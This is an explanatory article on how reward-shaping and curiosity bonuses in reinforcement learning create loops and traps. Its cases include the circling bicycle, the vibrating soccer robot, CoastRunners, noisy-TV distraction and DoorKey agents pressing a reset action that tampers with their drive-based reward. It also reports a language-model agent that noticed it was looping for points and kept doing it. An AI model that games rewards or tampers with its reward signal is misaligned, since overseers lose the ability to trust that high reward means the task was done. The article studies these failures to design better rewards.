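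On each lap, the bicycle approaches the goal for half the circle and moves away for the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained while approaching, a circle with a radius of 20 metres earns 40 metres' worth of reward per lap, so 25 laps earn as much as riding straight to a goal a kilometre away. Riding straight earns reward about three times as fast, but the reward stops on arrival.

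Some later accounts differ on where the bicycle circled. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on bonuses for completing simple language instructions, says it circled the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm describe it circling the start, so the agent may never have learned how much reward the goal gave. The circles earned reward, but the description doesn't establish that they earned more than reaching the goal would have.

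Klassen uses a smaller example. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent then gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it without limit, so no finite goal reward is large enough to make reaching the goal optimal. Subtracting 3 for each backward move fixes this, because a round trip then has a total reward of −2. Potential-based shaping generalises this idea.

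Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained an agent that could both balance and reach the goal. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues later reproduced the original mistake on a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent started in the corner opposite the goal, and the episode ended when it reached the goal or after 10,000 steps. Every move right or down earned a bonus of 1, and γ was 0.99. The shortest trip takes 38 moves and collects discounted bonuses worth about 32, plus whatever the goal pays. Stepping right and left until the step limit collects about 50.

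Over 100 episodes, averaged across 50 runs, the agent with this bonus got worse at reaching the goal as it discovered the loop. When the researchers converted the same advice into a changing potential, the agent learned considerably faster than one with no advice. However, Forbes and colleagues report that later work proved this conversion does not always preserve the optimal policy.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a simple bonus in cart-pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for as long as possible. The bonus rewarded moving the cart in the direction of the pole's lean. It did much less harm than the grid bonus, because a policy that keeps collecting it also keeps the episode going. But it still changed the optimal policy, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would earn no bonus and could earn more reward by letting the pole wobble slightly.

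### The soccer robot

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reported a similar problem with a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. According to Forbes and colleagues, the robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example to explain how an agent can alternate between touching and not touching the ball without trying to win.

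Vibrating is the same two-step loop as in the corridor, with almost no travel. At γ = 0.99, a touch on every second step forever is worth about 50 times as much as a single touch. A touch bonus of one fiftieth of the goal reward would therefore make vibrating forever worth as much as scoring one goal immediately.

Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that are not potential-based, and gave methods for constructing safe bonuses for subgoals. For the soccer robot, a safe bonus would reward making contact with the ball and penalise losing it. Rewarding only the first touch would also stop the vibration, but the robot might still run to the ball when another position would serve the team better.

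Wang and colleagues found the same mistake in a reward function that a language model wrote for DoorKey. The function gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and solved the task in about 5% of attempts. With the γ of 0.99 used in training, an agent that repeatedly takes two steps forward and turns would get a discounted reward of about 1.3 over a long episode, while the task reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

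To fix this, the researchers checked short training runs for a high total reward combined with a low success rate, and asked the language model for a new reward function when they found this pattern. With this and other automatic checks, agents reached 98% success on DoorKey, compared with 2% without a bonus. But the pattern does not prove that an agent is looping. In a test with only three runs per condition, removing this check raised success on another task from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the check had been rejecting useful rewards.

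### The CoastRunners boat

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, which rewards hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it still scored 20% more than human players. It also scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, so the problem was in the reward, and a better learning algorithm would have had no reason to finish the race.

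DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's setup, however, these points were the agent's whole reward, so there was no separate reward for finishing that they could outweigh. The points favoured looping because the targets reappeared, and completing the race would have stopped the agent from collecting more.

OpenAI suggested training the agent to imitate human players, adding human feedback, or letting the agent learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is usually to finish. The post does not describe an agent that was fixed. Other changes that might help, based on the corridor example, are rewarding each target only once per race or adding a large enough reward for finishing.

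*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a simplified version called Boat Race. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall. Every second square has an arrow pointing clockwise, and the agent earns 3 points for entering it in that direction. It loses 1 point for every step. If it steps on and off one arrow square, it earns 3 points and loses 2, for a gain of 1 every two steps. Driving clockwise around the track gains the same, because the agent reaches a new arrow square every two steps. The two behaviours are therefore equally good under the reward, whatever the discount.

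Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, earned high reward in Boat Race but scored poorly on a hidden measure of progress. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained agents on the progress measure so that they would complete laps. This measure increases with each clockwise move and decreases with each anticlockwise one, so stepping back and forth earns nothing.

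Some language models fall into the loop even without training on the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models a text version of the grid without explaining the task. GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off a single arrow square, noted in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, and continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove around the track and averaged 24 points in 50 steps, out of a possible 25 or so. GPT-5-mini averaged 9. It would have earned more by driving laps, so the reward did not force it into the loop.

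### Once per episode, or less each time

The simplest way to prevent an agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly is to award it only once per subgoal in each episode. *ELLA* does this for each instruction, citing the bicycle example as the reason. The reward function must then keep a record of which bonuses it has awarded. The agent should also have access to this record, because a square is no longer worth visiting once its bonus has been awarded.

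The detour is still a problem, so *ELLA* also subtracts the bonuses when the agent finishes the task, after adjusting them for the discount. In the corridor, the agent would receive b at step 5 and lose b/γ¹¹ at step 16. These cancel in the return, so the longer trip is worth 0.851 whatever the size of b. An agent that collected the bonus and never finished would still keep it, so b must also be small enough that failing with the bonus is worth less than succeeding, which in the corridor means less than about 0.95.

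Bonuses that shrink with each visit are another defence against endless loops. Suppose the subgoal gives a bonus of 0.1/√N on the Nth visit across all of training. The first bonus is far above the looping threshold of 0.019. By the 28th visit the bonus has fallen below the threshold, and the direct route would be better even if the bonus shrank no further. Each round delays the goal by two steps, and the loss from that delay stays the same while the bonus falls. Any bonus that shrinks towards zero will eventually be too small to justify looping, but with a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.1, this takes about 2,800 visits.

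*Goal Hijacking* recommends bonuses that shrink with the visit count N, arguing that their total is finite. This is true of a bonus that halves on each visit, but not of the two standard count bonuses, 1/√N and 1/N. After 10,000 visits, these add up to about 199 and 9.8, and both totals grow without limit. The argument therefore works for them only if delay reduces the agent's return. With no discount and no penalty per step, an agent could still collect more reward by looping forever than by reaching any goal, although each bonus would be tiny.

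Shrinking the bonus with repeated visits does not prevent detours during training. If the agent can collect the bonus at most once per episode and the coefficient is 1, the detour stays worthwhile for the first 322 visits. Every other new place starts with its own full bonus, so in a building with a thousand side rooms, the agent has a separate incentive to enter each one. In an environment with an endless supply of new places, the bonuses never run out. Some of these detours help an agent find the goal, but they become wasteful once it knows the way.

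Detours can also persist after training if the visit count resets each episode, as it does in some novelty bonuses. With a bonus of 0.1/√n for the nth visit within an episode, the best policy in the corridor is to visit the subgoal 30 times and then leave. The agent always reaches the goal, but it takes 74 steps instead of 10, and further training won't shorten the route because this policy is already optimal.

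Fading bonuses can also do harm within an ordinary training budget. Wang and colleagues trained PPO agents for 3,000 episodes on a 5-by-5 version of DoorKey, which agents with no bonus solved in 99.8% of their last 100 episodes. Adding a random network distillation bonus with a coefficient of 0.1 cut success to 13%. In a separate test of several coefficients, success was 100% at 0.01, 15% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. The larger bonuses may not have faded enough by the end of training, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

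## Bonuses that reward noise, danger or control instead of useful knowledge

A shrinking bonus prevents endless loops only if it keeps shrinking towards zero. A prediction-error bonus levels off above zero where outcomes are random, so the agent can keep earning it without learning anything.

### Errors that learning cannot remove

Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin any number of times. It predicts each result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) from the share of heads so far, and its bonus is β times the squared error. The expected squared error is 0.5 on the second toss, 0.275 on the eleventh and 0.2525 on the 101st. It never falls below 0.25, because the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5.

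The part of the error above 0.25 comes from reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines as ignorance that more data can remove. The remaining 0.25 comes from irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which would persist even with infinite data. A bonus meant to encourage information gathering should reward only reducible uncertainty, but a prediction-error bonus rewards both.

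With γ = 0.99, tossing the coin forever is worth 25β, even to an agent that already knows the coin is fair. If β is above 0.04, tossing is worth more than a goal reward of 1, however close the goal is.

Burda and colleagues point out that, besides missing data and randomness, prediction errors can arise because the predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple for the problem, or because training fails to find the best predictor available. A deterministic machine can therefore have the same effect on the bonus as a coin toss if the agent can't see how the machine works.

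### The noisy television

The usual example of such a trap is a television showing static, which changes unpredictably from frame to frame. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's early curious agents. The first proposed remedy was Schmidhuber's 1991 bonus for improved predictions.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television into a simulated 3D maze. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. PPO never found the goal with this reward alone, but with a prediction-error bonus as well, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

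The researchers then added the television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower with both image codes they tested, but agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran for long enough.

One of the two codes came from an inverse model like the one Pathak and colleagues used to filter out leaves moving in the wind, which the agent cannot affect. The filter probably failed here because a change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so encoding the screen helps the inverse model identify the agent's action.

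### Noise in ordinary games

Burda and colleagues built the television because they hadn't seen the problem in their earlier game experiments. It appeared in their next study, where the noise came from "sticky actions". The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore couldn't tell whether its next step would take it across.

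In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next frame ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Burda and colleagues report that its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 8,152 for random network distillation (RND). In another Atari game, *Venture*, the same prediction-error bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712.

Unpredictable events sometimes coincide with what the designer wants. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a curious agent that played *Bowling* better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. The researchers think the flashing scoreboard after a strike attracted the agent, because the flashes were hard to predict. In *Pong*, however, a curious agent playing against the computer tried to prolong the game rather than win it.

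OpenAI calls RND "immune" to the noisy television because the agent predicts the output of a fixed network, which involves no chance. This holds only if the network's input is not noisy. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested RND in a world where half of the locations produced random observations. When the networks received the television's pixels, each visit gave the predictor a new pattern, so the agent fell into the trap. When they received only the agent's state, the agent avoided the trap but still spent nearly half of its late training in the noisy part of the world. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) makes the same point about novelty bonuses in general, because a noisy region keeps producing new observations.

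Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is hard in practice. According to Hou and colleagues, most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data before they can filter out noise, and by then the agent has wasted much of its early exploration.

### Dancing with skulls

Once RND agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the points they knew how to get reliably, they often began to interact with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game.

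Their tentative explanation, which they did not test, is that dangerous positions are hard to reach, so they are rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience and their RND bonus stays larger. If this is right, the agent was receiving a bonus for observations that were rare because they were hard to reach, whether or not they led to anything useful. The training method also did little to discourage danger. The bonus return continued past "game over", so the main penalty for dying was having to replay familiar rooms.

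The same agents rarely reached the level's last room, which lies behind two doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key opens one door and is then used up. To reach the last room, an agent must therefore leave two easier doors closed and save the keys. Opening the easier doors earns reward immediately, and the bonus gave the agents too little incentive to wait.

### The alarm environment

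*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, a theoretical study by Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), also centres on an early choice that the agent cannot undo. It describes a machine whose alarm goes off at most once, at a moment the agent can't predict. The agent's first button press permanently puts the machine into one of two modes.

In inspection mode, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then switches off. In play mode, the display first shows a random reading unrelated to the alarm, but it stays on and then shows a random colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses. Display readings alternate with alarm readings, and the agent can detect the alarm in both modes.

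The agent already knows how the display works, including the odds of each colour, so it only has the alarm to learn about. It starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm reading, 1/8 at the second, and so on.

### Comparing policies by their records

Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by its record of actions and observations. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone with A's record could use it to fake the record B would have produced. That person can use random numbers and the known rules of the machine but doesn't know which possible world is real. The fake must have very nearly the right probabilities in every possible world, and A may run for longer than B. If B's record can't be used to fake A's in the same way, A explores strictly better.

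*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) makes a similar argument, proving that the value of trying an option for information never rises when its readings become noisier. This is because an agent with clean readings could always add the noise itself.

An inspecting agent's record can be used to simulate the record of any other policy. For a play-mode record, one copies the alarm readings and generates the display from the known odds. The reverse is impossible because, until the alarm rings, a play-mode record looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, however long the agent has waited. Anyone using that record has to guess whether the alarm will ever ring. If the agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, which is 0 for an agent that always inspects and 1/2 for one that never does.

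This standard is demanding because it considers the worst case, in which the delay is longer than the agent has waited, so the error stays at 1/2. After reading the alarm ten times and finding it silent, an agent in play mode that trusts its starting probabilities puts the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025. For most purposes it has the answer, though it gets it 21 steps into the run instead of at the first step.

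### Why the best-paid policies skip inspection

An agent that inspects gives up only the use of a display from which it can learn nothing. Even so, Viteri and colleagues prove that several common bonuses are highest for agents that skip inspection.

A count bonus rewards variety. The machine has four readings, labelled 0 to 3, and both a blank display and a silent alarm count as 0. After inspection, nearly every reading is 0, so the bonus keeps shrinking. If the bonus is 1/√N the Nth time each reading appears, an agent that inspects earns at most 20.6 in 100 steps. An agent in play mode that always presses the button for the higher digit sees 2 and 3 about 25 times each, plus the zeros from the alarm, and earns about 30. The proof that playing earns more than inspecting covers every run of 64 steps or more. Over an infinite run, every policy's total is infinite, so the bonus no longer favours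 either choice.

A surprise bonus rewards each observation with −log₂ of the probability the agent assigned to it. At startup, all four readings are equally likely in both modes, so the answer about the alarm earns 2 bits, the same as a random display. After that, the random colour earns 1 bit at every display reading in play mode, while the blank display earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, play mode is worth about 51 bits more in total than inspection. The optimal policies skip inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

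Empowerment gives the same result for a different reason. In play mode, the button the agent chooses determines the digit, so the agent has one bit of influence over each display reading. After inspection, no button affects anything. Average empowerment is 0.5 bits per step for an agent that always plays and 0 for one that always inspects.

Empowerment wasn't designed to measure learning, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* says it is unclear how empowerment relates in theory to bonuses that improve an agent's model. In the alarm machine, control over the display leads to nothing further, but in richer environments control and discovery may go together. Lidayan and colleagues recorded adults and children playing Crafter without instructions, and found that players who unlocked more of the game's achievements also had higher empowerment. Their measure of information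 gain showed no such relationship, perhaps because a player can score highly on it by trying many actions that have no effect. The correlation with empowerment doesn't show that seeking control led to the discoveries, since making tools also gives a player more control.

Bonuses for visiting a wide range of states have the same problem. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, one action moves the agent to a state that reveals a hidden bit, and the other moves it to one of two states at random. The random action spreads the agent's visits more evenly, so an agent following the optimal policy always takes it and never learns the bit.

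### Which bonuses reward better exploration

An information-gain bonus rewards the agent only for changes in its beliefs about which world is real, so the random colours earn nothing. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment works. In the alarm environment, an agent that inspects earns one bit immediately and another bit, on average, from the later alarm readings, while an agent in play mode earns both bits from the alarm readings alone. Because the inspecting agent learns sooner, it earns more over any fixed number of steps and under any discount. Without a discount or a time limit, both policies earn 2 bits, so the bonus no longer favours inspection.

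Viteri and colleagues found the same pattern for the Brier bonus, which adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. Two other bonuses, called Absolute and Hellinger, also measure how far the agent's beliefs move, and both favour inspection in the alarm environment. They fail in another example, where the agent has to identify one of 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. Without discounting, the total bonuses are:

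| Bonus | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The Absolute bonus adds up the sizes of the changes in probability, and this total cannot exceed 2 in one step. A single large discovery can therefore earn less than a series of smaller ones, even if the smaller ones teach the agent less overall.

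Viteri and colleagues also prove that, with information gain or the Brier bonus, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher undiscounted total if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each one a starting probability above zero. This result doesn't cover the alarm environment, which has infinitely many possible delays. It can also fail when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, two bits that arrive 100 steps from now are worth 0.73, so an agent would choose one bit immediately even if the two later bits included it.

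These results assume that the agent updates its beliefs exactly, whereas practical methods such as VIME use approximations. Viteri and colleagues construct another score that directly measures how well one record can reproduce others. It rewards every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds, but they show that in general no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy. They tested simplified versions on 22 small planning problems. Compared with the Brier bonus, one version selected policies whose records reproduced unseen experiments better in 18 problems and worse in two. An earlier benchmark produced no wins over the Brier bonus, and the researchers claim no general advantage.

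The proofs concern policies that maximise the bonus alone, and a task reward can change the result. Suppose the machine also gave a task reward of 1 for correctly stating, just after startup, whether the alarm will ever ring. Inspection would be worth about 0.5 in task reward, because it would raise the chance of a correct answer from 1/2 to 1. With the surprise bonus and γ = 0.99, play mode is worth about 51β more, so the optimal policy for the combined reward would inspect if β were below about 0.01 and skip inspection if it were higher. The proofs also do not show whether a learning algorithm would find either policy.

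## How trained agents behave, including failures the reward does not call for

Training does not always find the policy that earns the most reward. In several recent experiments, most agents failed to solve the task even though solving it would have earned more reward than anything else they could do.

### The DoorKey task

DoorKey belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks that researchers use to test exploration. In the 8-by-8 version, a wall with a locked door separates the agent and the key from the goal. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 area in front of it. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens and closes doors), and "done" (which normally has no effect).

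The agent receives the task reward only when it reaches the goal, and the reward at step t is 1 − 0.9t/640. An agent that takes 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions, receives 0.976. One that reaches the goal at step 640, the last step allowed, receives 0.1, and one that runs out of time receives nothing.

### Three needs and a reset action

Metoyer added a bonus modelled on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs (to explore, to grasp and to open), each between 0 and 1. They start every episode at 0.5 and grow by a fixed amount g per step. A view that is new in this episode lowers the explore need by 0.1. Picking up an object lowers the grasp need by 1, and opening or closing the door lowers the open need by 1, though no need can fall below zero. The drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the bonus for a step is the amount by which D falls:

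bonus = D before the step − D after it

If the needs do not grow, picking up the key reduces the grasp need from 0.5 to 0 and earns a bonus of 0.25, and picking it up again earns nothing. If the needs do grow, D rises on steps that relieve no need, so the bonus for those steps is negative.

In some runs, the "done" action also reset all three needs to zero, so an agent could earn 0.75 immediately by taking it at the start of an episode. Doing so is a form of tampering, or wireheading, in which an agent acts on the reward signal or its inputs instead of on the task.

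### Why relief cannot earn more than 0.75

Without discounting, the bonuses over an episode of T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Each intermediate drive is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The initial drive, D₀, is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the final drive cannot be negative, so the total is at most 0.75.

Discounting can only lower this total, because the return subtracts each intermediate drive at one step and adds it back, slightly discounted, at the next. The argument also holds for the reset action, which only sets D to zero. An agent that presses it on every step receives 0.75 for the first press and nothing for the rest.

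A failed episode earns no task reward, so its return is at most 0.75. Solving the task can earn much more. For example, with a growth rate of 1/160 and a 17-step route, pressing reset once and then walking to the goal gives a discounted return of about 1.55.

Growing needs could in principle cancel this advantage on a long route, so Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts and replayed it with the bonus. With the reset action available, pressing reset once or twice on the way to the goal returned at least 1.46 on every layout. Without that action, the shortest route returned more than 0.75 on every layout at growth rates up to 1/30. At 1/20, it returned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts, but dropping the key and picking it up again on the way raised the lowest return to 0.97. The optimal policy may therefore press reset or repeat an event that earns the bonus, but it still finishes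 the task.

Metoyer made this check after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only part of it. But agents with the same limited view usually solved the task when they had no reset action, so the limited view alone can't explain the failures below.

### What the agents did

Metoyer trained PPO agents for 2 million steps at two growth rates, with and without advantage normalisation. PPO scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better the result was than the agent predicted. Normalisation rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience to a standard spread. The last column shows how often agents pressed reset late in training.

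| Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset | Steps spent pressing reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18.9% |

In total, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the reset action and 71 of 80 succeeded without it. Metoyer repeated the test in KeyCorridor, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. None of the 20 runs with the reset action succeeded there, but all 20 without it did, as did all 20 with no bonus.

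With normalisation on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs using the task reward alone. Adding the bonus at growth 1/160 raised this to 20, but making the reset available as well cut it to 1, which is worse than with no bonus.

### Failing to learn, or learning to tamper

All 80 runs met Metoyer's threshold for repeated tampering, which was more than five presses per episode, but this does not show that the agents learned to press the button instead of doing the task. An agent choosing among seven actions at random would press on 14.3% of steps, or about 91 times in a full episode. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed less often than that.

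Their other choices were also close to random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.946. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with the reset action, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 without it. Agents with the reset action picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and their episodes lasted more than 600 steps on average.

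Few agents learned the task and then abandoned it. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically within the first 30,000 training steps. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and ended in failure, only 7 had ever achieved a success rate of 10% and then lost at least half of it. Most runs are therefore better described as failing to learn the task than as learning to tamper.

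The reset action, "done", affected what the agents learned. In three of the four settings, they pressed it far more often than agents for which it had no effect. With normalisation on and growth at 1/40, they pressed it on 71% of steps early in training, before the rate fell.

Metoyer's untested explanation is that random pressing keeps the needs low, so an agent with no skill already collects most of the available relief. Once the needs are near zero, picking up the key or opening the door earns almost nothing, so the bonus no longer guides the agent towards the goal. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they earned 93% to 96% of the 0.75 limit, less than half the return from solving the task.

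Losing this guidance could explain the failures with normalisation off, where PPO never solved DoorKey from the task reward alone. It can't fully explain the failures with normalisation on, where the task reward alone was enough in 11 runs. Metoyer also suggests that frequent bursts of relief dominate the normalised batches and drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

### Charging for the reset

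Metoyer then subtracted a price from the reward for every press, with growth at 1/160 and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

A penalty of 0.1 per press can matter even though the first press earns 0.75, because an agent that solves the task gets much of that relief anyway, from the key and the door. Metoyer calculated that, on a smaller grid and without the explore need, unpenalised presses raise the best possible return by only 0.012, and the optimal policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011.

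The penalty for each press also changes the return from acting at random. For an agent that presses on every seventh step, the discounted penalties over a full episode total about 0.14 at 0.01 per press and about 1.4 at 0.1 per press. The larger total exceeds all the relief the agent can earn, so acting at random becomes worse than doing nothing. This may be why the results changed so sharply between the two penalties, although Metoyer tested none in between.

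The penalty of 0.1 did not remove every effect of the reset action. Averaged over all of training, agents succeeded in 60% of episodes, compared with 90% without the reset action.

### A reward chosen by search

A designer can penalize a shortcut only after noticing it. Singh and colleagues' work on optimal rewards suggests searching instead for the reward function that produces the best results on the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a reward chosen this way would resist exploitation through a reset action that was absent during the search.

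Metoyer tried 240 reward functions on DoorKey and a second key-and-door task, using two search methods and selecting one winner from each. Each function could reward or penalise new views, pick-ups, drops and changes to a door or box. One winner gave the agent a bonus for new views and for the first pick-up, drop and door or box change in each episode. Agents trained with it solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 fresh runs, compared with 8 of 20 for the task reward alone.

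Agents trained with this reward solved a harder version of KeyCorridor, which the search had never used, in 4 of 20 runs. Agents trained with the task reward alone never solved it. Agents trained with the earlier hand-designed needs solved it in all 20 runs, but Metoyer had specified that only the key and the locked door counted in that task.

Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with the searched reward and a free reset action. The agents solved the task in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without the reset. Their average success rate over training was 14%, about half the 29% that agents achieved with the task reward alone. Late in training, they pressed reset on 7.9% of steps, again less often than a random agent would.

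The first study's program missed some events, including every door opening in the first episode of each parallel copy of the environment. For the follow-up, Metoyer corrected this and, unlike in the first study, published the test plan before the search began. The collapse happened again, so the missed events are unlikely to have caused it.

### Small penalties and distractions

Agents can also get stuck when they have no way to tamper. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* describes the MysteryPath task, in which the agent has to find and remember an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start. The researchers used PPO to train six kinds of neural network, five of which had some form of memory. Those five succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts when the only reward was for reaching the end.

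Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent that knows the path never steps off it. Yet success fell to zero for all six networks. The agents stayed on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out, so they avoided the penalty but learned nothing about the path.

A tiny reward had nearly the same effect. The researchers gave the agent about 0.0008 each time it returned to a square it had already visited. At their discount factor of 0.995, collecting this reward forever is worth at most 0.16, while reaching the end within the time limit is worth at least 0.53. The success rate with the memory networks still fell to between 2% and 7%.

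In this task, adding either of two novelty bonuses brought the two best networks back up to between 53% and 62% under both the penalty and the distracting reward. One of the bonuses averaged only about a third of the penalty per step, so it didn't work by outweighing it. The same kind of penalty caused no collapse in another task, where the agent had nowhere to wait without being penalised.

### Farming the key

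In some of Metoyer's DoorKey runs without a reset action, agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again for the reward. The amount depends on g, the growth rate of the grasp need. Ten steps after the last pick-up, the need has grown to 10g, and relieving it earns (10g)², which is 0.004 when g is 1/160 and 0.25 when g is 1/20. This reward only makes up for what the agent has already lost as the need grew, but it arrives in one noticeable burst.

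Metoyer classed a run as farming if the agent failed to solve the task and made more than five rewarded repeats per episode late in training. With normalisation on, farming increased with the growth rate:

| Growth per step | Runs that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 18 of 40 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

Farming was a bad way to earn this bonus. An episode that ends with the grasp need at 0 and the other two at 1 has a total bonus of 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. The farming agents at growth 1/20 earned between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, and farming did not beat the best solution on any of the 200 layouts.

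No agent farmed this bonus with normalisation off, but turning normalisation off is a poor remedy because PPO then never learned DoorKey from the task reward alone. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training. At the fastest growth rate, the median run did this up to 28 times per episode. Nearly all the agents later stopped, and every run solved the task.

When every event earned a fixed bonus, including repeats, however, all 20 agents farmed the bonus, even with normalisation off. They picked up an object about 297 times per episode, close to the maximum of 320, and earned about 77 in bonuses. Solving the task earns less than 1, so the reward favoured farming, as in the corridor example. When agents could earn each event's bonus only once per episode, all 20 runs solved the task.

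Making the needs grow brought no benefit over this simpler rule. With a growth rate of 1/160, agents first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 when the needs did not grow.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed, including several about the causes of farming. One formula combined the growth rate, the discount factor γ and the bonus coefficient into a measure of temptation. It predicted that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would nearly eliminate farming, but 7 of 10 agents farmed at both values.

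Another hypothesis was that agents settle into farming because they have not yet found the goal. Metoyer tested it by starting agents in the goal room early in training, which should have cut farming to at most 4 runs in 20. Agents farmed in 10 runs, compared with 9 when they did not start there. Metoyer also expected farming to spread to KeyCorridor, and expected most agents to keep pressing reset and fail when the penalty for pressing it was 0.1.

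Calculations like those in the corridor example identify the optimal policy, but they were a poor guide to how often PPO would farm a bonus when farming was not optimal. Metoyer's results come from one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, on a few small grid tasks.

### Ordinary bonuses on five maps

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, examined how standard exploration bonuses change what agents do. They trained PPO agents on five MiniGrid maps, with ten runs for each combination of map and bonus. The bonuses were a visit count, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and an entropy bonus that rewards the agent for spreading its choices over many actions. They tuned the coefficient separately for each bonus and map.

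The bonuses helped most on maps where agents without a bonus sometimes failed. On the 8-by-8 DoorKey map, PPO without a bonus failed in 2 of 10 runs, while every run with the count or curiosity bonus succeeded. The same was true of RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. The entropy bonus didn't help on either map, and in RedBlueDoors it led to a policy that appeared to ignore the blue door. On a 16-by-16 version of DoorKey, only agents with the count bonus ever succeeded, in 4 of 10 runs.

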